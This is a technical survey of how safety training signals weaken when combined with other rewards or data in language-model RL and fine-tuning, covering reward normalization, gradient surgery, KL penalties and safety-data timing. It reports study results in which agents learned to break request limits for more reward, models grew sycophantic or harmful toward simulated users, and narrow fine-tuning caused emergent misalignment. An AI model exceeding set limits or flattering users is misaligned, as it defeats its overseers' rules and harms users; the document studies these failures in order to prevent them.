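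To show crowding out, the developer would still need the equal-exposure control, trained on the safety prompts alone at the same learning rate. If the mixed model does worse than this control on held-out safety tests, the developer could repeat the mixed run with a higher clipping limit to test whether clipping is responsible. A second control with a learning rate tuned for safety would show whether the shared rate is limiting performance on the safety task.

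## Several rewards added into one score

In RL, one answer often receives several rewards. A coding answer might get one for passing its tests, another for being short, and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Developers usually add these up and train on the total. The safety signal then applies to the same prompts and answers as the task reward, whereas most safety data in a training mixture has its own prompts.

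### How a violation earns a positive advantage

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt. Four are correct and earn 1, and the other four earn 0. One of the correct answers also breaks a safety rule, which costs it 0.1. The eight totals have a mean of 0.4875 and a standard deviation of 0.488. GRPO normalizes these totals within the group, so the violating answer's advantage is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.4875}{0.488} \approx +0.84$$

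The update makes this answer more likely. A correct answer that follows the rule gets +1.05, so the penalty makes a difference of only 0.2.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalizing each reward separately before adding them. If answer $i$ earns $r_{k,i}$ on reward $k$, and that reward has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group, the advantage is

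$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The example below leaves out this last step.

The safety reward is −0.1 for one answer and 0 for the other seven, which normalizes to −2.65 for the violating answer and +0.38 for the rest. Normalizing removes the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 10 would give the same numbers. The developer therefore has to set the importance of safety again through the weight on the safety reward.

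| Answer | Summed first | Separate, equal weights | Separate, safety weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, follows the rule | +1.05 | +1.38 | +1.04 |
| Correct, breaks the rule | +0.84 | −1.65 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, follows the rule | −1.00 | −0.62 | −0.96 |

With equal weights, the violating answer gets the lowest advantage in the group. If the developer keeps the 0.1 weight, that answer's advantage is still +0.74, so most of the improvement in the middle column comes from equalizing the weights.

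Normalizing rewards separately does have a smaller effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that summing rewards before normalizing them multiplies each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. In the example, this lowers the safety weight from 0.1 to 0.068. Rarer violations have smaller standard deviations, so their weights fall more.

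A larger penalty also works. With summed rewards, any penalty above 0.57 gives the violating answer a negative advantage. Even the penalty of 0.1 would be enough if all eight answers were correct, because the rewards would then differ only by the penalty and the violating answer would get an advantage of −2.65. When rewards are summed, differences in correctness outweigh a small safety penalty on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which are the prompts it learns most from about the task.

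### What GDPO changes

Liu and colleagues argue that rewards should be normalized separately because summing them first loses information. For example, two answers might be scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests, the totals are 0 and 1 when the other passes one test, and 0 and 2 when it passes both. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two cases produce identical advantages. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse.

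Leaving out the division separates these two cases, but two answers in the same group still get the same advantage if their total rewards are equal, even when their individual rewards differ. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds for continuous rewards.

This is a flaw only if the developer wants to treat some equal totals differently. GDPO has a different objective from the weighted sum, because it divides each reward's weight by how much that reward varies on the prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether this objective works better.

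Three groups have compared GDPO with GRPO on language tasks. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same training task with a newer version of the benchmark. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code. The figures are average accuracies in percent for Qwen 2.5 models.

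| Study | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tools | 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues, tools | 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, code | 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |

The four differences larger than a point all favor GDPO, but none reaches three points. Leaving out the division was much worse. In the tool-calling experiment, the 1.5B model trained without it never produced the required format in the final test, while the models trained with GRPO and GDPO did so 76% and 81% of the time.

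Hu and colleagues instead propose replacing the standard deviation of the total with a number based on how the rewards correlate. This did better on average than GRPO and GDPO at every size. But it changes only the number that divides the whole group's advantages, so an answer that scores above the group's average, like the violating answer in the example, would still get a positive advantage.

Neither GRPO nor GDPO prevents training from favoring an easy reward over a harder one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight by a quarter or a half hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. On the AIME competition problems, the model scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO.

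Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's AIME score rose to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for safety would be to give the task reward only to answers that follow the rule. In the example with eight answers, the answer that breaks the rule would then get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.77, the same as a wrong answer.

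*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports training logs in which four variants of GDPO all failed to beat a baseline that used a single combined score. It attributes this to separate normalization diluting the correctness signal, and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The logs are weak evidence for that diagnosis, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

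### Rare violations and amplified noise

No form of normalization helps if the group contains no violation. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its answers, the chance that a group of eight answers contains no violation is $0.99^8$, or 92%. The model learns nothing about the rule from those groups. With 64 answers per prompt, the chance would still be 53%.

When a safety reward barely varies, separate normalization can also turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose a classifier rates seven answers 0.99 for safety and the eighth 0.98. The eighth gets a safety term of −2.65, the same as if it were the group's only serious violation. He et al. describe this problem for any reward the model has nearly mastered. To address it, they weight each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch). This raised GDPO's accuracy by 0.2 points for the 1.5B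 model and 1.0 for the 3B model.

That remedy would be risky for safety. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a compliant answer and 0 for a violation, and violations occur 1% of the time. Its coefficient of variation is about 0.1, compared with 1 for a task with a 50% success rate. Of the two, safety would get about 9% of the weight. The coefficient can be equally low for a reward that has only noise left and for one that still catches a rare, serious failure.

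Filtering has a similar drawback. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training prompts by how much the rewards varied between answers. Prompts with little variation had small reward gradients, but the gradients from terms such as the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model, were as large as for other prompts. Training only on the prompts with the most variation improved performance. But a filter like this based on the summed reward would tend to discard a prompt with eight correct answers and one small safety penalty, even though the penalty is the only source of variation in that prompt's rewards.

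### When a reward improves

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a general condition for when training on a combined score improves one of its parts. They consider an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a small step, each probability changes by a factor of about $1 + \eta(s(y) - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The expected value of reward $r_m$ then changes by

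$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

averaged over prompts. A reward rises if answers that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

We can apply this covariance law to a safety penalty. Let $p$ be the share of answers that break the rule, $\lambda$ the penalty, and $g$ the average task reward of violating answers minus that of compliant ones. The law gives

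$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)(g - \lambda)$$

Violations become rarer only if the penalty exceeds the average gain from breaking the rule. In the example, the violating answer earns a task reward of 1 and the seven others average 3/7, so the penalty must exceed 4/7, which is the threshold of 0.57 found above.

When violations are rare, the model learns or unlearns them more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. With the same gap between $g$ and $\lambda$, a violation rate of 1% changes about eleven times more slowly than a rate of 12.5%.

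The law covers one small training step and assumes that training can adjust each answer independently, but in a real network the answers share parameters. Lu and Jiang found that the law accounted for some declines but not others. In an instruction-following task, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But when they trained a model to write short programs, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%, even though passing had a positive average covariance with the combined score. In mathematics, accuracy also fell from its peak, although almost none of the covariances were negative.

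### Nine ways of weighting the rewards

Lu and Jiang also tested nine existing methods for combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, including a plain weighted sum. The other four, including GradNorm and MGDA, work on the gradients. GradNorm balances the gradients' sizes, and MGDA looks for a direction that improves every objective. In the main test, they trained three small models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

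A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, which include those using the paper's own method, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. The outcome depended mostly on the model. Of the 19 runs, 18 used one of two Qwen 2.5 models, and the other trained Qwen3 1.7B with the plain weighted sum. Larger models also differed, with accuracy falling from 67% to 51% in Qwen 2.5 7B but rising from 31% to 80% in Qwen3 8B.

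A control run suggests that the other two rewards interfered with learning accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen 2.5 1.5B base model on accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 53.5%. When they trained it on a plain weighted sum of all three rewards, with the same prompts and number of steps, its final accuracy was 35.9%.

A likely reason is that the objectives conflicted directly. An answer earned the brevity reward if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the target shrank as the answers did. With the rewards combined, the model's answers shrank to 113 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. Its answers were 505 tokens when it trained on accuracy alone and about two tokens when it trained on brevity alone. However, the cosines between the three objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative, so measuring them would not have revealed the problem.

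Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks each reward's covariance with the clipped advantages used in the update. If the covariance falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% under the plain weighted sum, and accuracy ended 10.1 points below its peak instead of 14.9. The brevity score was lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.96.

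The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. When the target was within the covariance's normal range, COVER didn't help. A steadily growing accuracy weight might therefore have worked as well as the feedback. COVER also reduced the fall in the programming task from 14.1 to 9.0 points, but it didn't prevent a sudden collapse in a summarization task.

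Spectral decoupling, the remedy for gradient starvation that penalizes large logits, failed at every strength Lu and Jiang tried. The model ended up choosing tokens uniformly at random, even when accuracy was the only reward. The penalty was summed over a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Even at the weakest setting, the gradient's norm was about 2,500 times that of an ordinary accuracy run, so clipping left almost none of the reward signal. This form of the penalty is far too strong for RL, so the experiment doesn't establish whether starvation contributed to the interference.

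One dataset did include a safety reward, but a toxicity classifier scored the model's answers 0.999 for harmlessness before training, so there was nothing to learn from it. COVER still raised the harmlessness weight at every step, to about 70% of the total, because a reward that no longer varies has a covariance near zero. This didn't hurt performance on the other rewards here, but a controller of this kind can't distinguish a neglected safety signal from one that is already satisfied.

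Methods that set a limit on violations avoid this mistake. Girgis and colleagues raise a penalty's weight while violations exceed the limit and lower it afterward. They normalize each reward separately because, when rewards are summed, changing one weight also changes the relative influence of the others. This kept models closer to their limits in tests on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar scheme for robots.

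### A safety penalty that worked

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested adding a safety penalty to the task reward of a 4-billion-parameter model acting as an agent. In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the software didn't enforce the limit, so the agent could do more work and earn more reward by exceeding it. One copy of the model was trained on the task reward alone, while another also lost 1 point for any violation. A work score of 1 means the agent did all the work.

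| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row shows that the penalty removed most of the violations and kept most of the gain in ability. Shen added the penalty to the task reward before GRPO normalized the total, so summing rewards doesn't alone prevent a model from learning a safety rule. But Shen's condition requires the penalty to exceed the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rule and the best available by following it. The covariance law has a similar condition, but it uses averages over the answers the model currently writes.

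Violations were also common from the start, at a rate of 27.1%. If the answers were independent, only about 8% of groups of eight would contain no violation at that rate. About half would at the final rate of 8.3%, so the signal weakens as the model improves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a penalty can remove a violation that begins at 1%.

The training carried over to other situations. The model trained with the penalty on resource tasks was tested on 32 new tasks in which the rules about required evidence changed partway through. It completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules helped less, removing only some of the violations.

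After 128 updates with task reward alone, 97.9% of attempts on the request task ended in a profitable violation, even though only 25% of the training tasks rewarded breaking a limit. The other 75% of tasks didn't directly discourage the shortcut, because they allowed the same actions.

### How earlier safety training protects a model

RL changes rare behavior slowly, which can also protect a model. If the model almost never writes a harmful answer, RL has few chances to reward one. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a simulated user's satisfaction, and half of the simulated users preferred answers that would harm them, such as encouragement to keep using drugs. Safe answers could also earn high rewards.

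In the setting where the model acted as a therapist, larger chat models learned much less harmful behavior than small ones. Size alone didn't protect them, since two base models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as harmful as the smallest chat models under the same RL. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training made harmful answers too unlikely to be sampled and reinforced.

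The protection did not hold in two other settings, one for general advice and one for political questions, where larger models became more harmful than small ones. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed this pattern in the advice setting, which suggests that larger models responded to explicit reasons for caution but were also better at detecting when a user wanted approval. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, and neither did the models' answers before RL.

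One 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in harmful behavior for the first half of training, then became sharply more harmful and ended up worse than the smaller models. Lu and Jiang's analysis suggests how such a delay could arise. In a simplified case with two possible answers, each training step adds a constant amount to the log-odds of the higher-scoring one. A higher-scoring harmful answer that starts at a probability of 0.01% therefore takes only about twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

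This assumes the model samples the answer at all. In the runs by Eshuijs and colleagues, each model wrote about 3,000 answers, so a behavior with a 0.01% probability would probably never have appeared. A longer run would give it more chances. Shen also found violations after training on tasks where the original model had shown none in the recorded attempts.

Eshuijs and colleagues expect the protection to disappear when a model trains on answers it didn't write, as in SFT, because the data can contain harmful answers the model would never have produced. They trained only with GRPO, so they did not test this.

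## Reweighting, gradient correction and anchoring

The simplest remedies keep all the signals in one training run. A developer can give the weak signal a larger weight, correct the gradients before summing them, or add a penalty that anchors the model to an earlier version of itself. Researchers developed most of these methods for image recognition and translation and have only recently tried them on safety objectives.

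### Four rules and an example

A fixed weight multiplies one task's loss by the same number throughout training. Upsampling, which means drawing a source's examples more often than their share of the data, has the same average effect on the gradient. Both methods make up for rarity, but upsampling does so by repeating examples. If safety data goes from 4% of the mixture to 20% in a run of the same length, the model sees each safety example five times as often and may memorize it. Neither method can restore a missing signal, as when all answers to a prompt earn the same reward. If the model can fit the safety examples by using an easy cue, a larger weight also makes it learn that cue faster.

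GradNorm adjusts the task weights during training. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) describes its goal as balancing the lengths of the weighted gradients, $w_i \lVert g_i \rVert$. GradNorm also compares each task's current loss with its initial loss and gives more weight to tasks that are learning slowly.

PCGrad looks for conflict. If the inner product of two tasks' gradients is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

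$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

It then adds the corrected gradients.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one and minimize the length of the combined gradient $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$. A small step against this gradient lowers every loss, unless its length is zero, in which case no direction improves all the tasks at once.

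In the earlier example of imbalance and conflict, we can write the strong task's gradient as (10, 0) and the weak task's as (−0.1, 0.995). If we simply add the two, the weak task makes no progress. PCGrad changes the weak gradient to (0, 0.995) and the strong one to (9.9, 0.995), and their sum is (9.9, 1.99). The table gives each task's first-order progress under each rule, with the GradNorm and MGDA weights scaled to sum to 2. The GradNorm figures apply when both tasks are learning equally fast.

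| Rule | Weak task | Strong task |
|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 1.0 | 100 |
| Plain sum | 0 | 99 |
| Weak task's weight doubled | 1.0 | 98 |
| GradNorm | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| PCGrad | 1.0 | 99 |
| MGDA | 1.9 | 1.9 |

MGDA gives both tasks the same progress by giving the strong one almost no weight. Kurin and colleagues note that, in practice, implementations rescale the gradients first. Without rescaling, a task with a gradient of zero would receive all the weight, and training would stop. In RL, this could happen whenever the answers to each safety prompt in a batch all got the same reward.

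In this example, PCGrad's step is 1.01 times the strong gradient plus 2 times the weak one, which is almost the same as doubling the weak task's weight. GradNorm and MGDA also produce weighted sums of the gradients. All three methods differ from fixed weighting only in that their weights can change from step to step.

The rules address different problems. GradNorm corrects unequal gradient sizes but, like any weighting, can't change the angle between two gradients. PCGrad removes conflict but leaves a size imbalance unchanged when the gradients are orthogonal. None of the rules adds training examples for situations the safety data doesn't cover.

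### Whether the corrections beat a tuned sum

Kurin and colleagues compared several of these methods with the plain sum of the losses on image tasks and an RL benchmark. Once they added standard techniques such as early stopping and dropout to the plain sum, no method consistently beat it. They suggest that the methods had looked better in earlier work because they reduce overfitting, which the standard techniques also do with less compute. Most of the methods need a lot of compute because they calculate a separate gradient for each task.

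Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) make a slightly different argument in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, that tuned fixed weights are enough. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language. With Chinese or German as the other language, PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm all landed on the trade-off curve that the researchers had traced by varying French's share of the data from 10% to 90%. In most runs, the methods' weights barely changed during training, which explains why fixed weights could match them.

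The result for Romanian is closer to the case of safety data. Romanian had about 610,000 examples and French had 41 million, so Romanian's natural share was about 1.5%. A fixed 30/70 split gave the best test results on both languages, and it gave Romanian at least 20 times its natural share. The specialized methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on test data, although their training losses lay on the usual trade-off curve.

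The gains reported in earlier comparisons may have come from better tuning rather than a better method. When Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates, the choice of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as rerunning the best setting with different random seeds. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed by more than half. A model four times as deep trained about as slowly and improved results in both languages, so it was a better use of the extra computation.

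If every task's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), no other method can beat well-chosen fixed weights, because each of the best possible trade-offs can be reached with some set of fixed weights. But neural networks don't have convex losses, and equal weights can be a very poor choice.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, reexamined the dispute with harder combinations of tasks. They trained one network to predict 11 properties of molecules. With equal weights, it did 135.7% worse on average than separate networks. It did 53.62% worse with the best specialized method and 53.66% worse with fixed weights taken from a run of that method. This supports the claim by Xin and colleagues that good fixed weights are enough, but not the broader claim that equal weights are. Developers still have to find good weights. Another set, taken from a run with a different learning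 rate, did between about 50% and 95% worse than separate networks.

Gama and Grassi found that the specialized methods helped most when the tasks' gradients pointed in less similar directions. They didn't test language models or RL. Yang and colleagues compared 19 sets of fixed weights on street scenes and found that the better sets made the tasks' gradients more equal in length. Gradient length could therefore help a developer choose weights, though in the RL experiments by Wu and colleagues it poorly predicted how much performance on a task could still improve.

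A developer who only has to balance safety data against everything else can avoid most of this difficulty by trying several mixing ratios and comparing the results on held-out tests of both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

### Gradient surgery in language-model RL

In 2026, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* applied PCGrad to RL for language models. Its modular version checks for conflicting gradients separately in each part of the network, such as the attention or feed-forward block of one layer. Whole-model PCGrad can miss a conflict in one part if the others agree, or alter the gradients in every part because of a conflict in a few. The models trained on equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. The overall score also includes tests of instruction following and general ability.

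| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain mixture | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Both kinds of surgery raised the overall score by about four points, with the modular version less than one point ahead of the whole-model version. The modular version had a clearer advantage when the Llama model also trained on instruction following, scoring 32.6 overall, compared with 30.3 for whole-model surgery and 27.3 for the plain mixture.

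These results don't refute Xin and colleagues, who never claimed that an equal mixture was optimal. The 2026 paper also tried mixtures with 10% and 90% mathematics on Qwen, and even at 90% the model was worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. But three ratios, counting the equal mixture, are a coarse search, and the paper took most of its training settings from earlier work. Modular surgery does have an advantage in principle, because it can weight a task differently in each module, which a single mixing ratio can't do.

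Neither the training nor the tests included safety. This method would address a safety deficit caused by direct conflict with another task in particular modules, but it would do nothing for rare examples whose gradients didn't conflict with the rest.

### Seven methods with limited alignment data

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested remedies on emergent misalignment, a safety problem in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for behavior that is useful only in a narrow context, and tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to work with.

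They compared seven ways of using such data:

- Mixing trains the model to imitate the alignment examples along with the task data, with or without a larger weight.
- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the alignment examples close to those of the original model.
- A representation constraint does the same for the model's internal states.
- Gradient projection removes from the task gradient its component along the alignment gradient, so that a small task step leaves the alignment loss unchanged.
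- DPO on the alignment data runs alongside the task training.
- Safe LoRA restricts the changes made by LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, to directions associated with earlier safety training.
- O-LoRA trains separate LoRA matrices for the task and the alignment data and keeps them orthogonal.

Mixing in examples from a preference dataset without giving them extra weight slightly worsened behavior outside medicine. One likely reason is that some of the dataset's "better" answers were good only by comparison. A more diverse safety dataset worked better. Giving the original examples more weight improved general behavior, but the model learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse, and O-LoRA did so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots.

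The second experiment trained a version of Gemma with about 2 billion parameters on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model saw only examples of agreement. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. This sycophancy extended to questions about capital cities and medicine, though it was strongest in mathematics.

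The alignment data here consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and honesty, and the KL penalty and representation constraint also looked promising. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method, so the ranking is uncertain. Results varied widely between runs even without any remedy, whereas repeated runs in the medical experiment gave similar results.

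No method removed the need for relevant examples. In further tests, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. The same problem appeared more starkly in a toy experiment, where a model learned to assign colors to points according to a trigger word and then trained on reversed colors for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of trigger word fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but little else.

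In both main experiments, the model already behaved acceptably before fine-tuning, so the experiments tested whether alignment data can prevent forgetting and unwanted generalization, not whether a mixture stops a model from learning a new safety behavior. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to the narrow training task than misalignment confined to that task, which could explain the unwanted generalization without crowding out.

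### What a KL penalty gets from the same examples

Imitation tells the model which token came next in an example. A KL penalty supplies the original model's probability for every possible token at that position. The difference is visible in the gradient for a token's logit. For token $v$ at a position where the example contains token $y$, one common form of the penalty gives

$$\text{imitation: } \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y] \qquad\qquad \text{KL: } \pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

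where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others.

Suppose the original model would begin an answer with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "I" 20%, and the example begins with "I". Imitation pushes "I" from 20% toward 100%, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed the model. The KL penalty has zero gradient when the model is unchanged. If fine-tuning then lowers "Yes" to 30%, the penalty pushes it back toward 50%.

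A few hundred examples therefore constrain the model much more tightly. The model can memorize 300 answers while its behavior changes elsewhere, but it is harder to match the original model's full predictions at every position and still behave differently on similar prompts. Azarbal and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their alignment answers came from other sources, so imitation taught the model the dataset's style. If the original model had written the answers, imitation and this form of the penalty would have had the same gradient on average, and the penalty would only have removed sampling noise.

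*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* also used a KL penalty to confine bad medical advice to medical questions. The penalty can only preserve the original model's behavior, so it protects against forgetting but can't teach a safety behavior the model never learned. If the original model complies with a dangerous request, the penalty reinforces compliance.

The choice of data for the penalty matters too. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data itself. It also tested mixing in about 270 general examples, equal to 5% of the harmful data. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers that Qwen 2.5 7B gave to general questions after fine-tuning on four harmful datasets.

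| Remedy | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty on the fine-tuning data | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Random general examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Same kind of prompts, model's own answers | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Selected general examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty worked but could block learning. On arithmetic with swapped operator meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at zero. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the problem may be limited to tasks that directly contradict what the model has already learned.

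Mixing worked much better here than in the medical experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, though both used about the same number of examples. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that no single property of the added data explained why studies disagree. Much of the difference came from the evaluation, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

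Kaczér and colleagues got the best results by selecting examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. They also removed refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent. The error factor suggests that this selection works because such examples provide little gradient while the model is aligned and a large one as soon as it drifts. But each figure comes from a single run, and the developer needs misaligned models of roughly the right kind.

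### Projecting the safety gradient

Gradient projection can also protect capabilities from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on small sets of general examples and remove from the safety gradient any component in the space they span. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, the corrected gradient is

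$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - UU^T g_{\text{safe}}$$

To first order, a safety step then leaves the loss on the general examples unchanged. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with adding 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, and higher is better.

| Training | Harmful requests (StrongReject) | Instruction following | Short factual questions |
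|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety data | 97.3 | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety and general data | 71.4 | 58.6 | 3.5 |
| Safety data with projection | 94.8 | 60.3 | 2.9 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and recovered some of the lost abilities. But it further weakens a crowded-out safety signal, because it shrinks the safety gradient wherever that gradient overlaps with the general one. It helps safety indirectly, by reducing the need to mix in general data.

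Mixing in the general data lowered the StrongReject score by 26 points, and with DPO from 97.7 to 57.3, almost back to where it had started. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 20 points with SFT and 17 with DPO. If each run made the same number of passes through the safety data, this comes close to the equal-exposure test and is some of the strongest evidence that other data can weaken a safety signal. It doesn't identify the cause, which could again be conflict with examples of compliance. In a comparison of training tokens, the general examples raised the total from 4 million to 25 million.

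### Leaving out examples with large gradients

A developer can also protect safety by filtering the task data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, suspected that the examples with the largest gradients do the most to undo earlier safety training. Their method drops examples with unusually high or low losses, then trains on the 20% of each batch with gradient lengths closest to the median. They fine-tuned three chat models on four ordinary tasks in turn, without safety data. The figures are percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

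| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random 20% | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| 20% nearest the median gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% with the smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

The random selection shows that training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Average task performance with the median selection was about the same as with all the data, or better. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety best but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Many of the examples with large gradients had very short answers, unlike the longer ones the chat models normally give, so a mismatch in format may have caused much of the damage.

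Clipping gradients helped much less, with 31.2% of attacks still succeeding on Qwen 2.5. Clipping shrinks a harmful update but keeps its direction, whereas selection leaves the example out of training. A KL penalty toward the original model barely helped, with 33.5% of attacks succeeding, so its success in the experiments by Azarbal and colleagues doesn't carry over to every setup. Selection needs about 51% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

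This remedy addresses forgetting caused by a few disruptive task examples. If the training mixture also included safety data, the same filter could further weaken a weak signal. A dangerous request that the model still answers has a large gradient when the target is a refusal, so the filter would tend to discard the safety examples from which the model still has the most to learn.

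## Giving the weak signal its own stage, teacher or parameters

A developer can train on safety in a separate stage, use a separate teacher model for it, or confine what the model learns about safety to a dedicated set of parameters. This reduces competition from other training signals while the model is learning, but the finished model still has to combine safety with everything else.

### When to start the safety data

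Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens each. One version received safety data from the start, one after 20% of the tokens, one after 60%, and one never. Until its safety data began, each version was trained only on text rated as safe. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

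With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models, both immediately after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After a further round of fine-tuning on grade-school math, the 20% start did best.

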